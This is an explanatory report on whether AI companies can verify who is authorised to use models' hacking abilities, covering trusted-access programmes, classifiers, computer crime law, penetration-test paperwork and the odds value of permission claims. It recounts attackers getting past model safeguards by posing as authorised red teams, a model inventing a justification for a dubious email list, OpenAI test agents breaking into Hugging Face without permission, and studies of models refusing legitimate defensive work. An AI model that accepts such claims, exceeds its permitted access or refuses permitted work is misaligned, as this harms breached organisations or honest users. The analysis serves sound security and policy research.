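# Can AI companies verify who is authorised to use advanced hacking capabilities?

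## Background: why AI companies need to know who is asking

Several AI companies restrict who may use the hacking abilities of their most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each let security professionals apply for access that blocks less of their work than the version everyone else gets. This depends on the provider, the company that runs the model, being able to tell a professional who has permission to attack a computer system from someone who doesn't, even though the two may send identical requests.

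### Vulnerabilities, exploits and the people who look for them

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do something it should not allow. An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of the mistake. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives an example from V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. V8 skipped a safety check when it converted certain values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If V8 then used that number as a position in a list, it could wrongly assume the position was inside the list and omit its usual check. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory belonging to other parts of the program. The check missing from the conversion is the vulnerability, and a web page that triggers it and takes control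 of the memory would be the exploit. An attacker would generally need a second flaw to escape the compartment in which V8 confines such code. OpenAI's model found both flaws, and the company reported them to Google, which issued a fix.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate tasks, and defenders do both. A flaw that looks serious may be harmless in practice, and a working exploit is the surest proof that it can do harm.

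Some people attack systems for a living, with permission from the system owner (whoever has the right to give it). In a penetration test, a tester attacks a system to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. A red team imitates real attackers more fully, to test an organisation's defences as a whole. A bug bounty is a system owner's standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws within published rules. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) points out that these people use the same methods as criminals. For example, a researcher may have to try breaking into a server to learn what an attacker could do to it.

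### What current models can do

AI models now do much of this work. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security research. According to Shao, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of the Linux flaws, 588 were new. The Linux exploits could give a person with an ordinary account on a machine complete control of it. In July, researchers using OpenAI's best model at the time had built less than a fifth as many. Evidence from outside OpenAI supports the Firefox count. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated the flaws as high severity and has shipped fixes for many of them.

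To break into a whole network, an attacker usually needs more than one exploit, first to get in and then to move from machine to machine. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can do this on simulated company networks. The hardest simulation, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than the earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two general-purpose OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading model in July, never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

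That result should be discounted somewhat because no security team was watching the simulated network and a set-up error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9 notes. Riley adds that neither GPT-6 Cyber nor GPT-6 Astra got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges. OpenAI nevertheless places both models in the top tier of its risk scale, "Critical". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can either produce working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. When OpenAI first applied the label to Astra, in August, it said that it could not rule out this level of capability, which is a weaker claim than having observed it.

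The institute also ran its test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, and the public does not get the models in that state. The results therefore apply most directly to the capabilities a provider gives to users it decides to trust.

### One request, three senders

Suppose a user sends a provider a few thousand lines of code and asks it to "find vulnerabilities in this code and show that they can be exploited". The code is a payment page that hundreds of online shops use, and it is open source, so anyone can download it.

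Suppose three people ask an AI model to find flaws in software that many shops use, and to write exploits for those flaws. The first maintains the software and wants to repair the flaws, then test her repairs with the exploits. The second is a penetration tester hired by one of the shops, who will include the flaws and exploits in a report to that shop. The third is a thief who will run the exploits against every shop that is slow to install the repair. A good answer would be the same for all three. Security people call such a request dual-use because the answer helps both defenders and attackers.

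OpenAI used almost the same example when it opened its first programme for vetted security users. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) says that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could lead to responsible repair or help somebody break into a system. The word "my" does not help much to distinguish the two, because someone who has stolen the code can also claim to own it.

The text of a request does carry some information. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) grades requests by how much of an attack the answer would carry out. Checking a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing, and scanning it for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing an exploit for each flaw does the main technical work, and finding vulnerable machines on the internet and running the exploit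 against them does nearly all of it. The payment-page request is one step below full automation on this scale.

They advise providers to judge requests by this technical content, the likely harm and the likely benefit to defenders, because users can hide a bad purpose and providers cannot reliably infer it from the request. This is sensible, but a provider that follows the advice will answer similar requests in the same way, even when one comes from the payment page's maintainer and the other from a thief.

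### Refusals and classifiers

Providers apply two defences to all users by default. The first is training the model to decline some requests. The provider writes a policy on what the model should decline, then trains it on examples that people and other models have produced from that policy. The trained model declines in its own words and often offers a safer alternative.

The other defence is a safety classifier, a separate automated system that scans requests and answers and flags or blocks some of them. Anthropic builds its classifiers by giving its own Claude models special instructions or training. Several classifiers can monitor a conversation at once, each for one kind of harm.

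OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the response to a request can depend on whether OpenAI has approved the user. The example is a request for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. An ordinary user of GPT-5.5 might get a notice that the system had flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk, with a link to apply for access. Or the model might decline to write the exploit and offer a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. An approved user who sent the same words received the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on.

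Figures that OpenAI published in August 2026 show that the two defences work independently. OpenAI measured how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. It completed 2.0% for approved users without the outer screening, so its trained refusals alone stopped nearly all of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

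A classifier needs categories. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published four:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
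| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing repairs, analysing logs | Allow |

Under these rules, the maintainer, the tester and the thief who make the payment-page request may all get a list of the more obvious flaws, but none of them gets an exploit. Anthropic says that in the high-risk category, context separates legitimate cases from harmful ones: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A classifier with access only to the conversation cannot determine this, so it blocks these requests from everyone.

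Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes earlier cases of developers and researchers being blocked while doing harmless work.

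Both defences act on the text of the user's messages, any attached files and the answer, so small changes in wording can decide the outcome. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests that asked for identical actions and differed only in their opening lines. All three refused one version and carried out the other.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in requests from a student competition. The students were defending live systems against professional attackers, so all 2,390 requests were legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused more often when students said they had permission or were on the defending team (21.8% against 11.6%). When the researchers removed those statements and sent the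 same tasks again, the rate fell to 13.7%. The percentages will have changed with newer models. But a newer model that accepted such statements would be no better at telling who is authorised, because an attacker can make them too.

### What a provider would have to know

If the text does not show which of the three senders wrote it, the provider has to learn something about the sender from elsewhere. Trusted-access programmes are meant to do this. The provider checks applicants, then blocks less of the security work of those it admits. OpenAI's current programme is Daybreak, Google's is Fairwind, and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work alongside the company's other safeguards.

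In May 2026 OpenAI named three things it would need to know with more confidence before it could widen access: who the user is, which systems are under attack, and whether anyone has authorised the work. AI companies also need to know what the user means to do with the result. The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others, so they cannot be reduced to whether the user is trustworthy.

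In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asked for a test of the React exploit on a live website, giving only the site's address. The version of GPT-5.5 for ordinary approved users declined. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for users it had checked more strictly, wrote the attack and tested it on a local practice server. The stricter checks gave OpenAI more information about who was asking, but they could not establish who owned the website.

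Knowing who owns a system does not show that the owner agreed to let someone break into it. Riley recounts that in July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing a task OpenAI had set them. It was clear who was running the agents and whose systems they had entered, but Hugging Face had not given them permission.

Now suppose that the shop in the earlier example did sign a contract with its penetration tester, and that the contract covers the payment page. The tester finds five flaws, reports four and sells the fifth. He used his real name, the shop owned its website and the permission was valid. He could have typed exactly what an honest tester would type to the model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* forbids requests with stated malicious intent at every level of access, but this tester did not state any.

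A user with good intentions may also lack authorisation. A student who suspects that a local clinic's booking system is leaking patient records may break into it only to prove it and warn the staff. A provider could be right about her motives and still be helping with a break-in that the clinic never agreed to.

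## What authorisation is, and how human testers prove it

Permission to attack a computer system has five parts: a system owner allows a named tester to take certain actions against a certain target between certain dates. The shop that hired a penetration tester for its payment page might have agreed to the terms in the middle column below. Each entry in the right column changes only one part.

| Part | What the shop agreed to | A change that removes the permission |
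|---|---|---|
| System owner | The shop's head of technology signs | The shop's freelance web designer signs instead |
| Tester | Two named employees of a security firm | One of them hands the job to a friend |
| Target | The payment page and the server behind it | The tester follows a flaw into the card company's server |
| Permitted actions | Finding flaws and exploiting them without disrupting sales | The tester takes the page offline to prove that it is possible |
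| Dates | 1 to 12 June | The tester tries one last exploit on 20 June |

Any of these changes can turn lawful work into an offence, even though in most rows the tester would type much the same commands as before. So nobody is authorised in general. A tester with twenty years' experience and a clean record still has no right to hack a shop that never hired her.

An early American conviction depended on whose computers the defendant had permission to use. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, had an account with explicit permission to use Cornell's computers. He wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, to demonstrate how poor network security was. It got into other institutions' computers through software bugs and guessed passwords, and spread far faster than he had expected. Machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical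 research centres. A jury convicted him, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 1991, in an opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*. His permission at Cornell did not cover everyone else's computers. The court also held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to get into those computers, not that he meant to do damage.

All five parts depend on a decision by the system owner, who is not part of the conversation between the user and the AI model. The user can describe the permission or paste in a copy of it, but neither proves that the shop agreed. Even an honest tester can be wrong about having permission, for example if he does not realise that the web designer had no authority to sign.

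### What the law treats as unauthorised

Computer crime statutes differ in their details, but unauthorised access is their common trigger, as the legal scholar Orin Kerr observed in *Cybercrime's Scope*. The main such statute in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its text, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, makes it an offence to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. The offence covers any computer used in or affecting commerce between states or with other countries, which includes practically every computer on the internet.

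Congress defined "exceeds authorized access" but not "without authorization". A person exceeds authorized access by using their permitted access to a computer to obtain or alter information they are not entitled to obtain or alter. A first offence can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the person did it for financial gain, to further another crime, or to get information worth more than $5,000.

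Good motives are no defence under this text. The student who breaks into the clinic's booking system to warn the staff has still intentionally entered it without permission and obtained information. The Act separately makes it an offence to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, and "damage" includes making a system unavailable. A tester who has the shop's permission to enter its server may still commit a crime by deliberately shutting it down.

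For years it was unclear whether someone who broke an owner's rules about using a computer also lacked authorisation. The Supreme Court answered much of this question in June 2021, when it decided *Van Buren v. United States* by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's page on the case. Nathan Van Buren had access to a government database for his work and broke the rules by using it for personal reasons. The Court held that he had not violated the Act.

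Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, explains that the Court treats permission as a gate, which is either up or down for a whole computer or for a part of it, such as a file or folder. An outside hacker gets past a closed gate to the whole computer, while an inside hacker is allowed on the computer but gets into an area that is off limits. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so his bad reason for looking did not count as hacking.

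Similarly, the shop had let in the hired tester who sold one of its flaws, so under *Van Buren* his access was probably authorised, even if the sale broke other laws.

In a footnote to the ruling, the Court declined to decide whether a gate has to be technical, like a password check, or whether a limit in a contract or policy can also count. Kerr prefers a test based on passwords and similar checks, and thinks the Court left lower courts to work out the details. Under that test, a contractor whose login still works after her contract ends might argue that she is still authorised to use it. A tester who breaks through a password check on 20 June is in a weaker position, because only the shop's permission made that lawful, and it ran out on 12 June.

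In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. The department added that claiming to do research is no "free pass" for someone who, for example, looks for flaws in devices in order to extort their owners.

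This definition does not mention the owner's permission. The student at the clinic might satisfy it if she were careful, and she would still have broken into a system without authorisation. The policy also gives her limited protection, because it only instructs federal prosecutors. It does not bind state prosecutors, and JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* points out that it has no effect on civil claims. The Act lets victims sue for certain kinds of harm, including losses of at least $5,000 in a year, and the cost of investigating a break-in counts towards that figure. An AI company that adopted the department's definition would have to judge whether a user was acting in good faith, which is at least as hard as finding out whether the clinic gave permission.

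### Britain's unfinished reform

Britain's equivalent law, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, treats access as unauthorised if the person neither controls access to the material nor has consent from someone who does. Under this definition, which is close to the five-part one, a penetration tester with the owner's consent is already within the law. The pressure for reform comes largely from researchers who lack that consent, such as those who scan the internet for vulnerable machines or follow a criminal gang onto its own servers.

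The UK government has promised security researchers a statutory defence that they could rely on in court. In May 2026 it said it would update the Computer Misuse Act through a National Security Bill, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports, citing people briefed by officials, that the defence would be very narrow. It would cover only scanning internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, before confirming that it was real. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, which is about 300 people, or 0.4% of the country's security workforce.

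These researchers would also have to do the testing themselves, without directing junior staff or automated tools. The Record notes that nobody has settled whether the defence would cover work by an AI system. If a tester tells an AI agent to scan a network and leaves it unsupervised, it is unclear who counts as the tester under the definition.

The government reportedly worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. British companies reply that the United States, Germany, France, Belgium and the Netherlands have less restrictive rules, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, objects to tying the defence to certificates and job titles, because much good research comes from people who have neither.

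Martin (2026) reports in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that the bill was still to come in early December 2026. On 9 December the government published a National Cyber Action Plan and repeated its promise of a defence for companies that test other organisations' security. Martin reports in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* that the plan does not specify who would qualify or what safeguards would apply.

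The American policy excuses people based on their purpose and how careful they are, while the British proposal, as The Record describes it, would excuse them largely based on their credentials. An AI company can check a credential more easily than a purpose, but neither shows whether the system's owner gave permission.

### How professionals put permission in writing

The client and the tester normally settle all five parts in writing before a penetration test begins. The contract, often called a statement of work, sets out what the client is buying, the price and the deadline. A second document, the rules of engagement, lists the web and network addresses to attack and the ones to leave alone. It also covers forbidden methods, testing hours, and what to do if the tester finds customer records or signs of a real intruder.

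Testers who may run into a guard or a police officer also carry an authorisation letter, usually a short one, signed by someone senior at the client. It gives the testers' names, the nature of the job, the dates and the telephone numbers of people who can confirm the details at any hour. These contacts prove permission better than the signature does, since anyone can type a letter. A guard who has doubts can ring the client, preferably on a number that did not come from the letter. Testers can also use the contacts to reach someone who can restart a server if it stops responding overnight.

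Not everyone at the client can confirm that a test is authorised. A red team is often testing how staff react, so the client tells only a few people about it. Someone who calls the front desk to check could be told, honestly but wrongly, that there is no test.

An AI company that receives such a letter is less able to check it than the guard is, because the company does not meet the tester in person and the client's contacts are not expecting its call. If it relies only on what the user pastes into the conversation, it has a copy of the letter and a telephone number, both supplied by the person whose claim it wants to check.

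Bug bounties need no individual letter because the system owner publishes permission for anyone who keeps to the rules. These rules list the systems that researchers may attack and usually forbid some methods, such as knocking a service offline or reading other customers' data. Many programmes add a legal safe harbour, in which the owner declares that research within the rules is authorised and promises not to sue researchers or report them to the police if they follow the rules in good faith.

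This is the easiest kind of permission for an AI company to check, because it can find the rules on the owner's website without relying on the user. It would still have to confirm that the user's target is one of the listed systems, and it could not know in advance whether the user would follow the rules. Under the safe harbour, the owner can give up its own right to sue, but it cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or waive the right of another company to sue if the researcher enters that company's server by mistake.

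### The testers in the Iowa courthouse

Two professional testers were jailed despite having a genuine letter of authorisation. In September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn set off an alarm inside the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa. They worked for the security firm Coalfire and had written authorisation from the Iowa Judicial Branch, the state's court system, to imitate an attack, according to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*.

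Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that the two men showed their papers to the deputies who came, which seemed to settle the matter. Their lawyer, Diaz (2026), writes in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that six officers from two agencies confirmed the job and told the men they were free to go. Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and decided in less than a minute to jail them. Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such a test.

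The men faced charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass, and the county attorney dismissed them in January 2020 (Coalfire, *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests*, 2020).

The sheriff disputed who owned the building, though nobody disputed who the men were or who had hired them. The state's courts used the building, but he claimed that the county controlled it. Diaz calls the affair a "turf war" between the two. The testers and their client also disagreed about which actions were permitted. The Judicial Branch confirmed that it had hired Coalfire, but said that the agreement "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building, according to SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*. The testers, De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), say in *De Mercurio and Wynn’s Joint Statement on Settlement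 with Dallas County* that their client had authorised physical testing at five locations.

The two men sued for wrongful arrest and defamation, and in January 2026 they agreed to drop the case in return for $600,000. A settlement does not decide who had the power to permit a test of the courthouse, although the men say this one confirms that their work was authorised. The sum does suggest that the county saw a serious risk of losing.

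If Diaz's account is right, the officers at the scene did everything one could ask of a careful AI company. They read the letter, questioned the men and confirmed the job, but the sheriff rejected their conclusion. Further checks would not have helped, because the state and the county had not agreed on whose permission the testers needed.

### Systems with two owners

The same problem is common online, because companies rarely own all the machines they use. Suppose the shop rents space on a hosting company's server, which also holds fifty other firms' websites. The shop can agree to an attack on its own pages, but not on behalf of the hosting company or the other firms, whose sites might go down during the test.

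The tester therefore needs the hosting company's consent as well. Large cloud companies often give it in advance, through published rules on which tests their customers may run. Smaller ones may want a request each time. A user who truthfully tells an AI model "this is our website" may still lack the hosting company's permission, and technical proof that he controls the website would not supply it.

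### A researcher who goes too far

A bounty hunter can start within the rules and finish outside them. Suppose the shop's rules let researchers attack the payment page using their own test accounts. A researcher notices that changing a number in the web address brings up another customer's order. She downloads ten thousand orders to show the shop how serious the flaw is, when she could have stopped and reported it.

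She has now lost the safe harbour, and a prosecutor could argue that she exceeded her authorised access. The Department of Justice says it wants to pursue similar cases, such as someone with permission to use one email account who knowingly reads other people's. If she had stayed on the payment page but run an automated scanner that the rules forbid, she would also have lost the safe harbour. But it would be less clear whether she had committed a federal crime, because *Van Buren* left open whether written limits like this can determine what access is authorised.

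System owners routinely want proof that a flaw is genuine before they act on it, The Record reports, which gives researchers a practical reason to push towards the limit of their permission. If a bug hunter testing an online shop asks an AI model to help her collect that proof, her request to retrieve one customer's order may look much like a request to retrieve ten thousand, and only the shop's rules determine where her permission ends.

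### Work that needs nobody's permission

Researchers do some of the most valuable security research on their own systems. Anyone may install the payment page's open-source code on their own computer and attack that copy, which makes them both the tester and the system owner. The software's maintainer, the hired tester and the thief can all do this.

The thief commits the offence of unauthorised access when he runs the exploit against a shop, or attempts to. Under British law he can be guilty of a crime before that, because it is also an offence to make an exploit intending to use it for unauthorised access. But that offence depends on his intent, and his code may be the same as the maintainer's.

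The maintainer could not give an AI company proof of authorisation for this work, because nobody is in a position to write the letter. But a company that asked for no proof would help the thief build his exploit.

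## Stated purpose and intent: what a user's claim is worth

When the maintainer and the thief each attack their own copy of the payment page, both have permission, and only their intentions differ. No letter can prove what either of them intends, so they can only tell the provider what the work is for, and the provider has to decide how much to believe.

Intent is separate from authorisation, so users fall into four groups:

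| | Means well | Means harm |
|---|---|---|
| Has permission | The hired tester who reports all five flaws to the shop | The hired tester who reports four flaws and sells the fifth |
| Has no permission | The student who breaks into the clinic's booking system to warn the staff | The thief who attacks every shop that is slow to install the repair |

Another difference is that a third party could confirm permission but not intent. If a user writes "the shop hired me", somebody could ask the shop, but nobody else can confirm her claim that "I want to repair the flaws". She may also mean it when she writes it and change her mind a week later. The dishonest tester, for example, may not have thought of selling anything until he saw what the fifth flaw was worth.

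The same person can also move between the groups. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. The attacker claimed to have collected genuine bug-bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. If that is true, they could have truthfully told an AI model that these companies had paid them for security research.

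### A claim that costs nothing to make

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it costs nothing and commits the sender to nothing, and nobody can enforce its truth. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the classic results: cheap talk can carry information if the sender and the receiver want similar enough things, but it can also end in what game theorists call babbling, where the messages carry no information.

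The maintainer has no reason to lie, because she and the provider both want the payment page repaired. The thief does have a reason, because he wants an exploit that the provider wants to keep from him, and he can make the same claim just as easily.

A claim of permission may start out as good evidence and lose its value once a provider relies on it. Suppose a model answers security requests the same way whether or not the user mentions permission. Some testers mention it out of habit, while thieves don't bother, so the claim is a fair sign of honesty. If the provider notices this and lets the model write exploits for anyone who claims permission, thieves will soon learn to claim it too, and the claim will no longer distinguish them from testers. If the provider then trains the model to distrust the claim, well-informed thieves will drop it, while honest testers who haven't heard about the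 change will keep making it and be refused.

A user's claim about their purpose would still be useful as evidence if it were harder for a thief to make than for a tester. Identity checks are one way to make it harder for the thief.

### Working the odds

A claim of permission that anyone can make may barely change the chance that a request is malicious. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, and that 90% of attackers and 60% of honest testers say they have permission. Of a million requests, 1,000 would be malicious, and 900 of those would include the claim. The other 999,000 would be honest, and 599,400 of those would include it. So 900 of the 600,300 requests with the claim would be malicious, or about 0.15%, compared with 0.10% of all requests.

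The calculation is shorter with odds. The provider takes the odds of malice before the claim and multiplies them by the rate at which attackers make the claim, divided by the rate at which honest users make it:

1 to 999 × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 1 to 666

A provider that refused everyone who claimed permission would therefore turn away 666 honest users for each attacker. The attacker could also try again without the claim. If the provider wrote exploits for everyone who claimed permission, it would serve 900 of the 1,000 attackers immediately, and the other 100 could get exploits by adding a sentence that claimed permission.

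The result depends on the assumptions, so here are some others. All of these figures are illustrative.

| Malicious share of requests | Attackers who claim permission | Honest users who claim permission | Chance of malice, given the claim | Honest users refused per attacker refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 60% | 0.15% | 666 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 10% | 0.89% | 111 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 60% | 0.05% | 1,998 |
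| 1 in 100 | 90% | 60% | 1.5% | 66 |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 60% | 14% | 6 |

In the third row, attackers make the claim less often than honest users do, so the claim is mild evidence of honesty. The last two rows show that the share of malicious requests matters much more than the claim. That share presumably varies with what users ask for. Few people who want their code checked for syntax errors are criminals, but the proportion is probably higher among people who want to break into a live website. A provider can therefore learn more from the request itself than from the user's explanation of it.

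Even when malice is very unlikely, whether to answer also depends on how much harm an attacker could do. With 666 honest users for every attacker, refusing is worthwhile only if helping one attacker does more than 666 times as much harm as helping one honest user does good. An explanation of a common type of flaw would rarely meet that test, but a working exploit for software that hundreds of shops use might. This calculation assumes that refusing stops both the attacker and the honest user. Refusing prevents less harm if the attacker can get the exploit elsewhere, and it hinders the honest user less if she can write her own.

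### Attackers who claimed permission

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, using its model Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the first targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of break-ins succeeded. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write programs and run commands, and Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it.

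The operators got Claude to take part by pretending the attack was defensive security testing. Anthropic's full report says they claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms, while its shorter summary says they told Claude that it worked for one. The operators also split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. The number of targets would not have exposed the lie, because a real security firm can easily have thirty clients. Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained activity and banned the accounts as it identified them over the following ten days.

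A much less skilled attacker used the same excuse. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions that researchers at OALABS recovered from a server he had broken into. He used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and usually told them that he was doing authorised red-team work or security research. The sessions record break-ins at at least 14 companies. Across all of them, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one.

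Most of those objections came when the attacker wanted to make money from the stolen data. The models often identified this as something a real red team would not do. A later request can therefore contradict a claim of permission that a model cannot confirm. But the attacker already had the data by then, and he eventually got a list of ways to profit from it, including extortion.

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, examines logs from many more users of AI models. Talos found that attackers rarely needed elaborate tricks. It was often enough to say that they were allowed to do something or that they owned the equipment. In one case, a model objected to a bulk-email scheme as "phishing-adjacent". The operator replied that the addresses belonged to past users of his own website. The model dropped its objection and invented an explanation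 for the evidence that the addresses came from somewhere else.

Some models in the Talos logs asked for proof. One refused to test a company's systems until the user supplied a link to a bug-bounty programme or a written scope. In other cases, the model went ahead once the user simply repeated that the work was for a bug bounty.

Talos also found users who seemed genuine. One had given the model the rules of a real private bug bounty, including which systems were off limits and what each kind of flaw would earn. In other cases the analysts found it hard to tell whether the user was working for a client or had made the client up to get past the model's safeguards. The analysts were reading the logs afterwards, whereas a model has to decide during the conversation.

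These cases make it plausible that a large share of attackers claim permission, but they do not provide the ratio needed for the odds calculation. Researchers found these attackers because they were careless or got caught, and many had succeeded. The logs do not show how often honest testers make the same claims, or how many attackers gave up after a refusal.

### How models respond to the claim

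A claim of permission can also count against an honest user. In the study of student defenders described earlier, Campbell and colleagues found that models refused more often when students mentioned permission or a defensive role. The gap was wider among requests that also contained attack vocabulary. The three 2024 models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused 50.0% of these requests when they included such a mention and 28.7% when they did not. The researchers suggest that the claim may mark the request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned to associate claims of authorisation with attempts to trick them.

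The comparison has several weaknesses. The researchers identified requests that claimed permission by searching for keywords, including "our network" and "competition", which a student could write without claiming permission. Students may also have mentioned permission more often when asking for something risky, in which case the risk could explain the refusals.

The 50.0% refusal rate is based on very little data. Judging from the published percentages, only about ten of the 2,390 requests contained both attack vocabulary and a sign of permission, and about five of those were refused.

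In the second test, a language model removed the claims, and refusals became less common. This should give better evidence about whether the claims caused refusals, but only about 130 or 140 requests contained a claim, so the fall amounts to about a dozen refusals. The paper describes rewording the requests that the models had refused. If the researchers reran only those, the refusal rate could not have risen, and some of the fall may be due to chance, since a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The rewording could also change more than the claim. In the published example, a request for a tool "to train our cyber athletes" became one for a tool "to enhance our skills".

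The study's refusal counts are probably too high as well. The software that identified refusals agreed with human judges 80% of the time, and in a sample of 200 answers it counted 50% as refusals, while the judges counted 35%. Claiming permission may still have done harm, but the study is stronger evidence that it didn't help.

Tests from 2026 gave mixed results. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that four small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, refused more often when a claim of authority preceded a prompt. The study tested criminal law prompts, so the result may not apply to hacking. The same kind of claim had a much weaker effect in German than in French, which suggests that the models' responses depended more on the claim's wording than on its value as evidence.

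*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs of four models in which the prompt described the task as authorised penetration testing. Whenever a model refused at the start, one more message about authorisation got it to continue. Every run included the claim of authorisation, so the experiment does not show whether the models would have attacked without it.

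Other models fall between these extremes. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) sent real questions from a security forum to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The models almost always answered the harmless questions, and they fully answered 75.3% of the ambiguous ones, where the request was dual-use or the authorisation was unclear. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three runs out of five, so an honest user who is refused might succeed by asking again.

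None of these 2026 tests repeats the most useful comparison, which is to send leading models the same hacking request with and without a claim of permission. They do suggest that a tester who truthfully says she has permission cannot predict how saying so will affect the model's response.

In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) posed as a Wikipedia security engineer and asked Claude Code to test a login page. It refused and accurately explained why: "I have no way to verify you have Wikipedia's authorization". The researchers agree with this refusal, since they were playing an attacker. But they point out that a real Wikipedia engineer could have sent the same message, and that a model that always refused to test live systems would be useless to professionals.

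The model could question the user. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five chat models that the user had helped to develop them. All five rejected the unsupported claim. The researchers then asked each model to write a test that would tell a developer from an ordinary user. Claude declined. ChatGPT wrote questions but maintained that good answers would show only what the user knew. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote questions, marked the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although the answers drew on public information about the models.

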